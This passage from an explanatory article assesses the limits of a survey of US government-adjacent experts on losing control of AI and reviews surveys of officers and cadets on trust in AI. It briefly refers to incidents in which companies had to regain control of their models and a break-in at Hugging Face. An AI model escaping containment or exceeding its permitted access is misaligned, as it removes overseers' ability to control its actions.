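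There is little sign, however, that the institute suppressed unwelcome answers. It published the low estimates for extinction, the support for speed and the attacks on the idea of AGI. It also took advice on the questions from the Forecasting Research Institute, which is not known for alarmism. The exaggerations are mostly in the headings, the press release and the launch event, and readers can check them against the report's figures.

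A smaller problem is that every respondent saw the answer options in the same order. People tend to favour options near the top of a list, so this order may explain part of the gaps between threats in the rankings.

Respondents would probably be more worried if they were surveyed now. The survey opened soon after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. Respondents who gave loss of control a low probability because they trusted companies to contain their models had the most reason to change their minds. But the incidents could also have reassured some people, because the companies did regain control. Only a second round with the same questions could show whether respondents have become more worried.

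Given these limits, the survey is good evidence that some experienced people in and around the US government are seriously concerned about losing control of AI, but poor evidence of how common that concern is. It would still be hard to replace. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote it, said at the launch that her organisation had previously found this group very difficult to reach.

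### What other officers have been asked

Other researchers have questioned serving officers and cadets, but about trust and ethics rather than catastrophe. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran an experiment on officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges to find out what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) describes this conjoint experiment, which randomly varied several features of an imaginary system and measured how each one changed the officers' trust. An article he wrote for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes nearly 100 officers who each judged nine such scenarios, this time about fighting alongside machines. He warned that these officers did not represent the American armed forces as a whole.

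*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public in nine countries. The May 2025 experiment tested for both automation bias, in which people trust a machine's advice too readily, and algorithm aversion, in which they reject it even when it is good. The false report about the Chinese ship involved a similar error, because an analyst believed a chatbot too readily. Preventing such mistakes may depend more on how readily future officers trust AI than on their opinions about extinction.

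Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 about how acceptable they considered AI and cyber operations in war. The course trains officers for senior staff work, so these students are much closer to being military planners than most of the 111 Americans. Adding a few questions about loss of control to a survey like this one would show whether future planners share the Americans' concern. For Chinese and Russian officers, the main public evidence is still what they write in journals and newspapers, where they have more reason to be careful than in a confidential survey.
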